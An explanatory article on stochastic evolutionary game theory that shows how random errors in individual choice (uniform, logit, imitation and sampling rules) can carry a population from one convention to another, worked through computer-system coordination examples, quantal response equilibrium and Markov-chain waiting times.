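# How random errors in individual choice cause populations of agents to switch strategy

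## What a spontaneous strategy switch is

A spontaneous strategy switch is a change in which most members of a population give up one shared behaviour for another without any outside cause. It starts when people depart from their best option because they forget, misjudge, or are curious about the alternative. These lapses rarely have a lasting effect. Occasionally, enough of them happen close together that the alternative becomes the better choice for everyone else, who then switch too.

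A spontaneous strategy switch involves behaviour that people want to match. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) gives the rules of the road, dress codes and the ordinary meanings of words as examples, and describes a convention as "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Each person conforms because conforming benefits them when the others conform. Neighbouring groups can settle on different conventions, which causes problems where they meet. New South Wales and Victoria kept different railway gauges until late in the twentieth century, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch.

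Two literatures bear on such switches. Stochastic evolutionary game theory, the study of how populations behave in the long run when chance keeps disturbing them, began with Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990). Research on information transfer provides tools for tracing how one noisy process influences another. Researchers were working on such measures in the 1980s, and Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) introduced transfer entropy.

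### Two computer systems

Suppose 100 people own computers, and each runs either system A or system B. They work together in random pairs. Two users of A get 2 each, two users of B get 1 each, and a mixed pair gets nothing.

| Payoff to the user | Partner runs A | Partner runs B |
|---|---|---|
| User runs A | 2 | 0 |
| User runs B | 0 | 1 |

This is a coordination game, one in which each player does best by choosing what the others choose. An agent's best response is the strategy that pays it most, given what the others are doing now. Write x for the share of the population running A. A user of A meets another A user with probability x and so expects 2x, while a user of B expects 1 − x. System A pays more when 2x > 1 − x, that is, when x is above one third. Among 100 people, then, A is the best response if at least 34 of them run it, and B is the best response if 33 or fewer do. (The sum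 counts the person choosing among the 100, which makes little difference in a group of this size.)

Any game of this kind has such a threshold. Let a and b be the payoffs of strategy A against A and against B, and c and d the payoffs of strategy B against A and against B. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives the threshold for agents who care only about average payoff as (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)). With a = 2, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 1, this is again one third.

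Both "all A" and "all B" are conventions, meaning that everyone plays the same strategy and nobody gains by switching alone. The second condition makes them Nash equilibria, and a Nash equilibrium is strict if anyone who switches alone loses. All B is strict because someone who abandons B while the other 99 keep it sees their payoff fall from about 1 to about zero. This holds even though every user would earn twice as much under all A.

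The users don't simply see this and move together because the theory assumes they have bounded rationality, meaning they choose with limited information, foresight or computing ability. In Young (1993), *The Evolution of Conventions*, for example, each player best-responds to incomplete information about what others did in the past, and sometimes makes a mistake. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that assuming bounded rationality requires the modeller to state what agents do, which leads to a theory of how behaviour changes over time. Wallace and Young (2015), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, therefore treat an equilibrium as a point where the population comes to rest, rather than as a set of beliefs and strategies that are consistent with one another.

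Assuming that agents are shortsighted is less drastic than it sounds. Young (2015) argues in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that one person in a large, randomly mixing population could rarely change its course within a reasonable time, so looking further ahead would seldom help. Young grants that the argument is weaker for villages and small professional bodies.

Noise means random departures from the rule that agents otherwise follow, and the error rate is the probability that an agent departs from its best response when it chooses. The word "error" is slightly misleading, because the causes Young lists include not only inattention, experimentation and idiosyncratic beliefs but also changes in payoff that an observer cannot see, and a person who responds to such a change has made no mistake. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, also mentions experimentation and shifting preferences, but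 mainly emphasizes limits to rationality that the model leaves out.

The example also assumes that any user may meet any other and that all users share one threshold. Real users mostly deal with a few others, and *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) shows that a network can hold clusters with different strategies indefinitely. With payoffs like those of the two computer systems, a cluster can stay on A if each member has at least a third of its dealings inside the cluster, while a cluster of B users needs two thirds. Thresholds would also differ among people with different tastes for risk. In an example by Mohammadi and colleagues, with somewhat different payoffs, risk-seeking agents prefer A once about 2 percent of the population plays it, while risk-averse agents hold out until about 88 percent does. If the risk-seeking agents make up 30 percent of the population,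 they can stay on A while the rest stay on B, and average payoffs are then lower than if everyone played A or everyone played B.

### One deviation, a collective switch, and a push from outside

If all 100 people use B and one of them installs A, by accident or out of curiosity, the share of A rises to 1 percent. That is far below the threshold, so B is still the best response for everyone, including the person who installed A. That person earns nothing from each match and will most likely go back to B at the next opportunity. With an error rate of 5 percent, about five of the 100 users will be running A at a typical moment, though which five will change over time. "All B" in a noisy population therefore means nearly all B, and the presence of a few A users doesn't mean that a switch has begun.

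A collective switch is a move of most of the population from one convention to another. It is spontaneous when the agents' own errors cause it. Suppose errors happen to accumulate faster than users correct them, until 34 people run A. A is then the best response, so the remaining 66 users have good reason to switch to it, and no further error is necessary. Most of the people who change system in a spontaneous switch are therefore choosing correctly.

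Outsiders can bring about the same result by changing the payoffs. Suppose a converter lets an A user work with a B user and earn 1.5 from the match. A user then earns at least 1.5 from A whatever the partner runs, and never more than 1 from B, so all B is no longer a convention and ordinary best responses take everyone to A. A committed minority, a group that plays one strategy whatever the others do in order to change the convention, needs no new payoffs. If 34 users commit to A, A becomes the best response for the other 66. Ye and colleagues study deliberate efforts of this general sort to shift a population to a behaviour that better serves the common good. Sometimes one respected person is enough. Young writes of "norm entrepreneurs", such as a village elder who sets a public example in a close-knit group. Although the elder belongs to the population, the resulting change is not spontaneous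 in the sense used here, because the elder acts on a policy rather than at random.

Young describes the typical history of a norm as a long stretch without change and then a rapid replacement, as when foot binding, a norm in China for many centuries, almost vanished within a generation. Such speed is poor evidence that a switch was spontaneous, because any population with a threshold will move fast once past it, whether errors, new payoffs or campaigners brought it there.

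A change in payoffs need not produce a switch. In the early 1960s a change in United States law left people with essentially the same expected pension benefits whether they retired at 62 or at 65. Retirements continued to cluster at 65 until well into the 1990s, apparently because 65 had become the normal age to retire. The same kind of delay can occur in the two-computer game. If the payoff for a pair of A users rises from 2 to 4, the threshold drops from a third to a fifth. All B remains a convention, so careful users keep choosing B, but 21 errors would now be enough to dislodge it, down from 34. If a switch then occurred, both the payoff change and the errors would have contributed to it.

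This mixture complicates the distinction that *Social Norms* (Young, 2007) draws between norm shifts that follow changes in objective circumstances and those that follow changes in perceptions and expectations. Expectations may change because some neighbours erred, in which case the switch is spontaneous, or because somebody made an announcement. To call a switch spontaneous, an observer has to rule out both an announcement and a change in payoffs.

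### Why a switch needs errors, and why errors are enough

Suppose one randomly chosen user reconsiders in each period, and at first that nobody errs. If 33 or fewer people run A, the chosen user picks B, so the number of A users never rises and eventually reaches zero, where it stays. If 34 or more run A, the number never falls and eventually reaches 100, the whole population. Each convention thus has a basin of attraction, the set of population states from which error-free adjustment leads to it. The basin for all B is 0 to 33 users of A, and the basin for all A is 34 to 100.

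Chance still determines who reconsiders next in this error-free process, but whatever the order of turns, the population stays in the basin where it started. Blume proves more generally that the states error-free adjustment can never leave are exactly the strict equilibria.

To see what errors add, it helps to treat the population as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one and not on how the process got there. The state here is the number of A users. If it is 20, the chance of 21 in the next period depends on how many B users there are to pick from and how often they err, and it makes no difference whether the number was 19 or 25 a while ago. (Agents with longer memories fit in too, if the state includes the stretch of history that they remember.)

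If every user has a small, constant chance of choosing the wrong system, a switch from B to A is certain to happen eventually. From any state, the remaining B users could get their turns to choose one after another and each pick A, by error below the threshold and by best response above it. The population would then reach all A within 100 periods. The probability of this depends on the state, but there are only 101 states, so there is a smallest probability, δ, which is greater than zero. The chance that the population has not reached all A after k stretches of 100 periods is therefore at most (1 − δ)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. The same reasoning shows that a switch back is also certain to happen eventually.

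A switch is certain to happen eventually, but it may not happen soon. At an error rate of 5 percent, the chance that the first 34 users to come up are all different and all err is about one in 10^47. Including routes with setbacks, in which users err, return to B and err again, makes the chance much higher, but the argument that a switch is certain still gives no useful limit on the wait.

A spontaneous switch also depends on the population being finite. In a very large population, errors average out almost perfectly. Close to 5 percent of those who reconsider err in each short interval, and the share of A users follows a smooth, predictable path that stays inside its basin. Sandholm's lecture notes, *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the theorem behind this: over any fixed span of time, a large enough population will almost surely stay close to the predictable path. But if the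 population size is fixed, the prediction fails over a long enough time, because the population visits every state again and again. Sandholm calls the moves between conventions "rare but inevitable transitions". How rare they are in one direction compared with the other determines which convention is stochastically stable, meaning that the population still spends a positive share of its time there as errors become vanishingly rare.

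Spontaneous switching requires errors to keep occurring. After a single shock, error-free adjustment takes the population to the other strategy if the shock pushed it past the threshold, and back to the original one if not. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) therefore lets errors, which it calls "mutations", occur in every period, so that the population gets another chance to switch each time. Errors must also be possible in both directions. In a special case of Blume's model, everyone who errs picks B. A population on B then never leaves it, however high the error rate, and a population on A eventually switches to B permanently.

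## How errors in individual choice are modelled

If agents can always err, the population will eventually switch strategy. How soon it switches, and in which direction, depends on how likely agents are to err in each state of the population. Modellers use four main rules to describe these errors: agents may choose at random occasionally, choose strategies with higher payoffs more often, copy another agent, or best-respond to a few agents they happen to have observed.

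### Uniform errors

Under the simplest rule, an agent plays its best response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any strategy at random. Young used this kind of error, as did Mailath and colleagues. With two strategies, the random pick is the best response half the time, so the error rate is ε/2. The 5 percent error rate in the example of the two computer systems therefore corresponds to ε = 0.1.

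Under this rule, errors are lapses that have nothing to do with the stakes, so all errors are equally common. A person who installs A by mistake gives up a payoff of 1 when everybody else runs B, and almost nothing when 33 of the 100 run A, but the error rate is 5 percent in both cases. This is convenient because a modeller can compare two conventions just by counting the errors it takes to leave each.

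Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that the usual explanations of errors don't fit a constant error rate. If the deviations are experiments, people should experiment less when they already earn a lot or have long experience. If they are errors of calculation, they should be more frequent in complicated situations. In one of their games, two players who both choose strategy 1 get 8 each, and two who both choose strategy 2 get 6. A population on strategy 1 already earns the highest payoff in the game and has no obvious reason to experiment, but a population on strategy 2 might experiment in the hope of earning more. Bergin and Lipman prove that if error rates can differ between states, suitably chosen small rates can support any long-run prediction that the error-free process allows. They conclude that the error rates themselves need to be modelled.

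### Logit choice

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace such models to the psychologists Thurstone in 1927 and Luce in 1959, and to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. People mostly answered correctly when the difference was large and more randomly when it was small. In Luce's simplest formula, the probability of choosing an option is its intensity divided by the total intensity of all the options. The same formula can be used with payoffs in place of intensities. If one option pays 2 and the other pays 1, the better option is chosen two thirds of the time. The formula does not work if payoffs can be negative. It also gives odd results when both payoffs rise by the same amount. Adding 10 to each lowers the probability of choosing the better option from two thirds to 52 percent, although that option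 still pays 1 more than the other.

Logit choice avoids both problems by putting the payoffs in an exponent. If strategy i pays π_i, an agent chooses it with probability

p(i) = exp(β π_i) / Σ_j exp(β π_j),

where the sum runs over all the strategies. With only two strategies, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the payoff advantage of the strategy in question. Only differences in payoff matter, so adding 10 to everything changes nothing. The noise level is 1/β. For payoffs of 2 and 1, an agent with β = 0 tosses a coin. It chooses the better option 73 percent of the time at β = 1, 95 percent at β = 3 and 99.3 percent at β = 5. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, with 1/β as the temperature, and Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025), in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, accordingly write of cold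 players, who choose almost deterministically, and hot ones, who choose almost at random.

Under logit choice, agents make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff. In the earlier example of two computer systems, with β = 3, if everyone runs B, choosing A lowers a user's payoff by 1, and users choose A 4.7 percent of the time. If everyone runs A, choosing B lowers the payoff by 2, and users choose B only 0.25 percent of the time. When 30 percent of the population runs A, B's payoff is only 0.1 higher, and users choose A 43 percent of the time. Errors therefore become more frequent as a population approaches the threshold between conventions, which a uniform error rate cannot capture.

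The distribution of the noise affects how quickly errors become rarer as the payoff lost increases. Suppose an agent sees each payoff with a random amount added and picks whichever looks higher. If the added amounts follow the double exponential distribution, the result is logit choice. If they follow the normal distribution, the result is a similar rule called probit choice. Sandholm compares how fast the probability of an error vanishes as the noise shrinks. The rate is the same for every error under uniform errors, proportional to the payoff lost under logit choice, and proportional to the square of that loss under probit choice. The probability of an error that loses twice as much payoff therefore vanishes twice as fast under logit choice and four times as fast under probit choice. In some games this difference is enough to change which convention prevails in the long run.

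### Deriving logit choice from entropy

Logit choice is also the answer to an optimisation problem. The entropy of a set of choice probabilities is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i. It is zero when the agent is certain to make one particular choice, and greatest when all choices are equally likely, which for two options gives ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the agent sets its probabilities so as to maximise

Σ p_i π_i + (1/β) H,

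its expected payoff plus 1/β times the entropy, with the probabilities summing to 1. Let μ be the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives

π_i − (1/β)(ln p_i + 1) − μ = 0,

and so ln p_i = β(π_i − μ) − 1. Each p_i is therefore exp(β π_i) times a factor that is the same for every strategy. Since the probabilities sum to 1, that factor must be 1 / Σ_j exp(β π_j), which gives the logit formula. Entropy is a concave function, so the solution is the only maximum.

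For payoffs of 2 and 1 and β = 1, the sums work out as follows.

| How the agent chooses | Expected payoff | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better option | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| By tossing a coin | 1.50 | 0.69 | 2.19 |
| The better option 73% of the time | 1.73 | 0.58 | 2.31 |

Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, interprets the entropy term as the cost of computation. An agent that knows nothing can only choose between the two strategies with equal probability. To do better it must gather information or compute, which lowers the entropy of its choice. If each unit of entropy removed costs 1/β, the agent should continue only as long as the gain in payoff covers the cost. At β = 1, going from equal probabilities to certainty would cost 0.69 and raise the expected payoff by only 0.5, so it isn't worth it. Raising the probability of choosing the better strategy to 73 percent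 costs 0.11 and raises the expected payoff by 0.23. On this reading the agent is perfectly rational once its computing costs are included. Wolpert points out that the modeller can't deduct these costs from the payoffs of individual strategies, because they depend on the whole set of probabilities that the agent has to work out.

Others have arrived at similar trade-offs. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) measures information processing by relative entropy, which is how far the final choice probabilities are from the ones the agent started with. Mattsson and Weibull (2000) assume that avoiding mistakes takes effort, and they derive logit choice for one particular form of that effort.

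Wolpert also derives the formula without any costs, from the position of an outside observer who knows a player's average payoff and how the others play, and assumes nothing else about the player's choices. The observer's most cautious guess is the set of probabilities that fits that average and has the highest entropy, which measures how unsure the player is about what to do. This is again logit choice. The formula is the same if the observer instead knows the entropy and assumes that the player does as well as possible given that uncertainty.

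### Copying others and sampling them

Agents who follow the Fermi rule do not evaluate strategies at all. An agent meets another member of the population at random, compares their payoffs, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_other − π_own))).

The Fermi rule is named after the Fermi–Dirac distribution in physics, which has the same shape. Logit choice between two options also follows this curve, and Madadi Asl and Sadeghi use it for players who switch between their own two strategies without copying anybody. Under the Fermi rule, an agent has a one-in-two chance of copying someone who earns the same, and sometimes copies someone who earns less. Under another imitation rule, which Sandholm describes, an agent copies only those who earn more, with a probability proportional to the difference.

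The Fermi rule suits people who can't work out what a strategy would earn them but can see how others are doing. An agent has to meet someone who uses the worse strategy to copy it by mistake, so errors are common where that strategy is common. If everyone uses B, nobody can copy A, so no one errs, however small β is. Noisy copying can therefore spread a strategy but can't introduce it, so a model of switches between conventions also needs some independent random choices. At β = 0, payoffs have no influence and the strategies' shares change only through chance copying, which is called neutral drift.

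Under the last rule, each agent observes a few others, assumes they are typical, and chooses the best response without noise, so errors come only from unrepresentative samples. In the computer example, a user who samples five people will choose A if at least two of them run it. When 10 percent of the population runs A, B is the better choice, but a sample of five contains two or more A users about 8 percent of the time. A user who samples 20 people would need to find at least seven A users, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time. As with copying, errors are impossible when everyone runs B, because every sample then contains only B users. Young's model therefore needs occasional mistakes as well as incomplete information, since only the mistakes can disturb a settled convention.

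The table compares the four rules in the computer example. It gives the chance that a user of the better system drops it on their turn to choose, for ε = 0.1, β = 3 and samples of five.

| Share running A | Better system | Uniform errors | Logit choice | Fermi rule | Sample of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | B | 5% | 4.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | B | 5% | 10.9% | 1.1% | 8.1% |
| 30% | B | 5% | 42.6% | 12.8% | 47.2% |
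| 90% | A | 5% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| 100% | A | 5% | 0.25% | 0 | 0 |

Logit choice and sampling look much alike when the population is between the two conventions, even though logit agents choose badly despite having good information, while sampling agents choose well given the poor information they have. In *Stochastic Equilibria*, Friedman (2022) compares noise in actions with noise in beliefs more generally. Friedman proves that in generalized matching pennies, a well-known family of two-player games, the two kinds of noise put the same restrictions on behaviour within any one game, so data from a single game of that family can't be used to distinguish them.

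Changing the game can distinguish sampling agents from logit agents. If all payoffs double, a sampling agent behaves exactly as before, because A still becomes the better choice at two users in five. For a logit agent with the same β, doubling the payoffs lowers the error rate when everyone runs B from 4.7 to 0.25 percent. A second test is to offer an option that is worse whatever the others do. With the converter described earlier, A always has a higher payoff than B, so a sampling agent would never choose B. A logit agent would still choose B 18 percent of the time at β = 3 if everyone else ran B.

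### Quantal response equilibrium

When everyone makes errors, the errors change the expected payoff of each strategy. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, include this effect in their definition of equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses by a noisy rule such as logit choice and expects the others to do the same, and these expectations match the resulting behaviour. It is a Nash equilibrium with noisy responses in place of best responses.

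Let p be the probability that a user of the two computer systems picks A. If everyone else picks A with probability p, then A pays 2p and B pays 1 − p, so the advantage of A is 3p − 1. With logit choice, the equilibrium condition is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3p − 1))).

At β = 5 there are three solutions. Two are noisy versions of the conventions, with A's share at about 0.75 percent in one and above 99.99 percent in the other. The third, at about 27 percent, is unstable and separates them. At β = 3 the only solution is 99.7 percent. If everyone expects all the others to run B, 4.7 percent pick A by mistake. But if people expect 4.7 percent to run A, then A becomes slightly more attractive, and 7.1 percent pick it. Expecting 7.1 percent leads to 8.6 percent, and that leads to 9.8 percent. The growth is slowest at around 12 percent but never stops, and then it speeds up until nearly everyone runs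 A. The equilibrium near B exists only if β is above about 3.1. Goeree and colleagues describe cascades of this sort, in which noise that would be minor in an individual decision shifts the behaviour of all the players.

In most models of switching, agents don't form expectations about each other's errors. They respond to what they see the population doing, errors included. Under what Sandholm calls the logit dynamic, the share of A in a very large population of logit agents still stops changing only where the equation above holds. At β = 3, a population would therefore leave B even if it were too large for errors to accumulate by chance.

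McKelvey and Palfrey show that as errors disappear, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, though not necessarily all of them, and that following the solution from β = 0 selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. In the example of the two computer systems, the probability of choosing A is 50 percent at β = 0, 80 percent at β = 1 and 99.7 percent at β = 3, and it approaches 100 percent as β increases further.

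### What the noise represents

The same formula can describe deviations with different causes. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) mentions two interpretations of the random amounts added to payoffs. They may be miscalculations, perhaps because information takes effort to process, or they may be real parts of the payoff that the modeller left out, such as a user's private liking for one of the systems. According to Goeree and colleagues, economists more often mean the second. The deviations might also be deliberate experiments, or they might come from turnover, as experienced people leave and newcomers choose before they know which strategies have high payoffs. Sandholm explains that in the biological version of imitation, a strategy is revised when one agent dies and another takes its place. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi use a single parameter,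 β, to represent imperfect knowledge of payoffs, imprecise perception, limited cognitive ability and the influence of the environment.

An observer can separate mistakes from stable differences in taste by having the same people choose twice. Suppose 27 percent of a population choose an option that pays 1 over another that pays 2. If everyone is equally prone to independent mistakes, about 7 percent will choose the lower-paying option both times. If 27 percent have a hidden reason to prefer the lower-paying option, the same 27 percent will choose it again.

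This difference matters greatly for collective switches. People with fixed tastes affect where a population settles, but their number doesn't fluctuate afterwards, so they never produce an unusual run of errors that carries the population past its threshold. They behave like people who make mistakes only if the hidden part of the payoff keeps changing from one choice to the next. Noise in beliefs is ambiguous in the same way. Friedman notes that a spread of beliefs may reflect one person's changing guesses or steady differences between people.

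Someone who experiments with A to learn about it should do so less as they gain experience, should have no reason to do so in the last round, and should stay with A if it turns out well. Slips don't follow this pattern, but they should become more common as the task gets harder, and people should reverse them after noticing. If turnover causes the deviations, they come mainly from recent arrivals and gradually stop if nobody joins or leaves. These tests all require records of each individual's choices, because the overall share of A in each period could be the same in every case.

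### Whether logit choice explains errors or only fits them

One objection to logit choice is that it is a convenient curve that does not explain how agents reason. Researchers usually estimate β from the same behaviour that the model is supposed to explain. Wolpert (2018) remarks in *A Predictive Theory of Games* that the logit version of quantal response equilibrium has served as "a convenient way to encapsulate bounded rationality".

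Haile and colleagues prove that quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any single game if the random amounts added to payoffs need not be both independent and identically distributed. In an example adapted from Goeree and colleagues, one option pays 2 and the other pays 1. Nothing is added to the better option's payoff, while the worse option's payoff is raised by 2 with probability 0.9 and lowered by 18 with probability 0.1. These changes average zero, yet the worse option looks better 90 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications assume independent and identically distributed errors, which rules out such examples. Under that assumption, the better of two options must be chosen at least half the time.

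That reply is sound, but it only partly answers the objection for the games that matter here. Haile and colleagues accept that the standard assumption makes the model testable, but add that it may rule out little in a symmetric game with two strategies. In such a game, the researcher fits one free parameter to one observed frequency, so a good fit to a single coordination game is weak evidence for logit choice. A better test is whether a β estimated in one game predicts behaviour in another with different payoffs. Logit choice has a known weakness on this test because, as Friedman reports, it tends to exaggerate how strongly people respond to the size of the stakes.

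Information costs provide an answer to the charge that the formula lacks a theory. In the model of Matějka and McKay (2011), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, an agent is unsure what its options pay and can study them before choosing, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty the study removes. The best plan leads to choice probabilities of the logit type, and the noise level equals the cost of a unit of information. The exponential form then has a reason behind it, and β means something that an experimenter can manipulate, since people should err more when payoffs are harder to read. (Wolpert's derivation from the observer's position can't do this job, because it concerns what an outsider should infer and leaves open how the player thinks.)

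Information costs, however, lead to a slightly different formula. Matějka and McKay derive a generalised logit in which prior beliefs matter too. The probability of choosing i is proportional to P_i exp(β π_i), where P_i is how often the agent would choose i on average across all the situations it considers possible. For an agent with no reason to favour either option beforehand, this is ordinary logit choice. But suppose a computer user expects B to be the better system nearly always, and so would choose A only 5 percent of the time on average. With β = 3 and everyone running B, that user's error rate is about 0.3 percent, compared with 4.7 percent under ordinary logit choice. A user who is confident enough in B won't check which system is better, and will never choose A. People who have lived with a convention for a long time are likely to have beliefs like these, so information costs give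 the least support to steady errors in the state from which a spontaneous switch has to start.

The two formulas also treat duplicate options differently. If an agent with β = 1 chooses between an option that pays 2 and one that pays 1, both formulas give the better option a 73 percent share. Adding an identical copy of the worse option lowers that share to 58 percent under ordinary logit choice. An agent with information costs treats the duplicates as one option, so the better option's share stays at 73 percent. Finally, the argument relies on entropy as the measure of mental effort. Mattsson and Weibull treat logit choice as the result of one of many possible costs of avoiding mistakes, and other costs would produce other patterns of error.

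## How errors carry a whole population from one convention to another

Mailath and colleagues introduce their theory with a dormitory of ten students who each own a computer running system A or system B. As in the earlier example, a pair who both use A get 2 each, and a pair who both use B get 1 each. The group is small enough to follow a collective switch from the first error to the last change of system, and to calculate how often such switches happen.

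A is the better choice when more than a third of the students run it, which here means at least four. This threshold stays the same when we account for students never meeting themselves, which can matter in a group this small. If four students run A, each B user faces four A users and five B users, and would earn 8/9 on average from A against 5/9 from B. The A users would earn the same from either. If three students run A, the A users would earn more from B, and the B users would earn the same from either.

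### Inertia, myopia and mutation

The model assumes inertia, myopia and mutation. Inertia means that not everyone reacts at once to what the others are doing, since people seldom replace a computer as soon as another looks better. Myopia means that those who do react choose the best response to the systems currently used in the dormitory, without forecasting changes. Mutation means that any student may, with a small probability, change systems at random. Inertia makes myopia more reasonable, because if only a few people change at a time, today's best choice will probably still be a good one tomorrow.

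In each period, students first choose their best responses, and then each student's choice independently flips to the other system with probability 0.1. The calculation is simplest without inertia, so for now every student adjusts in every period. All ten students are then on the same system before each round of errors.

### One switch from start to finish

Here is one way in which a dormitory could move from B to A.

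| Period | A users after best responses | Errors | A users after errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

In period 3, three students install A by mistake, one too few to cause a switch, so all three go back to B. In period 4, four students make that mistake. A's payoff is now about 0.8 and B's about 0.6, so in period 5 the six students still on B switch to A, and the other four have no reason to go back. Errors are as common in periods 5 and 6 as before, but they are now departures from A, and the students correct them.

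A switch therefore has two stages. Errors first have to coincide until the population crosses the threshold, and ordinary best responses then complete the move. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) traces the need for coincidence to the assumption that adjustment always favours the strategy that currently pays more. Below the threshold, adjustment works against A, so only errors can increase the number of A users. (This does not hold for agents who sometimes copy a worse-paid neighbour.)

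A move from all A to all B is harder. B becomes the better choice only when three or fewer students run A, so at least seven must switch by mistake in the same period. That leaves at most three to switch because B is better. Most of the students who change system are therefore making a mistake, unlike in a move from B to A.

### How often enough errors coincide

The number of errors in a period follows a binomial distribution. The probability of at least m errors among ten students is

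P(m) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k), summed from k = m to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k students out of ten. No errors occur in 35 percent of periods, one in 39 percent, two in 19 percent and three in 6 percent. At least four occur with probability 0.0128, and at least seven with probability 0.0000091.

If an event has the same probability p in every period, the expected wait for it is 1/p periods. The dormitory therefore leaves all B after 78 periods on average, and all A after about 110,000. If a period is a week, these waits are a year and a half and about 2,100 years. Leaving all A takes less than twice as many errors, but the wait is 1,400 times as long, because the errors must coincide and each additional error required makes that much less likely.

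The chance of a switch does not depend on how long the current convention has lasted. A dormitory that has been on B for 500 periods is as likely to switch in the next period as one that has just adopted B. The chance of going 78 periods without a switch is about 37 percent. Errors that fail to cause a switch do not accumulate, because each round of best responses removes them.

A switch usually involves no more errors than necessary. Of the departures from all B, 87 percent begin with exactly four errors, and 96 percent of those from all A begin with exactly seven. The minimum number of errors is therefore a good summary of how hard a convention is to leave. Theorists still compare conventions by how hard each is to escape, as in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), and the same method extends to games with many conventions.

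Putting inertia back shortens the waits. Suppose each student gets to reconsider in only half of the periods. Some of those who installed A by mistake will still be running it when the next errors occur, so four A users can accumulate from errors made in different periods. The expected time until the dormitory first has four A users falls from 78 periods to about 20, and the corresponding wait in the other direction falls from about 110,000 to about 4,000.

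Inertia also lengthens the second stage. Once four students run A, about three of the other six will reconsider in the next period and choose it, and the rest will follow over the next few periods. New errors could undo the crossing in the meantime, but the chance that the dormitory is back below the threshold one period later is about 1 percent. A crossing therefore nearly always leads the whole dormitory to switch to A, though it no longer guarantees this.

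### The share of time at each convention

If students adjust fully in every period, the dormitory is at either all A or all B after each round of best responses, and its history is a two-state Markov chain. Let p be the probability of moving from all B to all A in one period, q the probability of moving back, and s the long-run share of periods at all A.

Between any two moves from B to A there must be a move from A to B. Over a long history the two kinds of move are therefore equally common, apart from a possible difference of one. Moves from B to A happen in a fraction (1 − s)p of all periods, and moves from A to B in a fraction sq. Setting them equal gives

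(1 − s)p = sq, and so s = p / (p + q).

With p = 0.0128 and q = 0.0000091, the dormitory spends 99.93 percent of its time with everyone choosing A and 0.07 percent with everyone choosing B. These shares are the stationary distribution, the long-run fraction of time a noisy population spends in each state.

With inertia there are many states between the two conventions, but Blume shows that the same reasoning still works if we record the state only when the population is at one of the conventions. This record is again a chain with two states. Its probability of moving from B to A is the probability that a population leaving all B reaches all A before it returns to all B. Dividing this by the corresponding probability of moving from A to B gives the ratio of time at A to time at B in the full process.

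The shares don't depend on where the dormitory started, but the effect of the starting point takes time to fade. If a period is a week, ten students who all arrive with system B will probably still be using it a year later, even though their dormitory would spend less than a thousandth of a very long history with everyone using B. The system the students began with is therefore a better guide to a short record than the stationary distribution is.

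### Why independent errors can look coordinated

In periods 3 to 5 of the example, the number of A users in the dormitory goes from three to four to nine. The model contains no meeting, announcement or influential student, although an observer might suspect one from so large a jump. Each student errs independently, without knowing what the others are about to do.

The jump comes from the second stage. The six remaining B users have the same payoffs and see the same dormitory, with four A users in it, so they make the same choice. Their choices are independent given the state of the dormitory, but look synchronised because they all respond to that state.

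The same effect makes students resemble one another between switches. If half of a college's dormitories have settled on A and half on B, with an error rate of 10 percent in each, two students from the same dormitory have the same system 82 percent of the time, because either both follow the convention (0.9 × 0.9) or both err (0.1 × 0.1). Two students picked at random from different dormitories match only half the time. The pooled data would therefore show a strong association between dormitory mates, but this association is not evidence that their errors are connected.

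The jump looks more gradual if students replace their computers slowly, because the second stage then takes many periods. It also looks more gradual if students differ, since those with private reasons to prefer B may wait until A has seven or eight users, or never switch. Mailath and colleagues' example gives every student the same threshold, which makes the second stage as abrupt as possible.

### Shocks that reach everyone at once

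Errors can also be linked across agents from the outset. Blume sorts the early models by where the noise enters. Mailath and colleagues, like Young, add it to individual decisions, while the models of Foster and Young and of Fudenberg and Harris add it to the movement of the population as a whole.

In evolutionary biology, a strategy is usually considered evolutionarily stable if a population that plays it can eliminate a small invasion by another. This test covers only a single disturbance, and both conventions in the dormitory pass it. Foster and Young were dissatisfied with the test, so they asked where a population spends its time if the disturbances never stop. They showed that the answer can differ from what the older test implies.

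Their starting point is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. For the two computer systems, with x again the share running A, the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 1).

The right-hand side is negative below the threshold of one third and positive above it. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in discrete time for the perturbed positive definite replicator equation* (Albrecht, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2020), Foster and Young add the noise directly to the shares. A random movement in x then shifts the whole population towards A or B, even if individual errors do not coincide.

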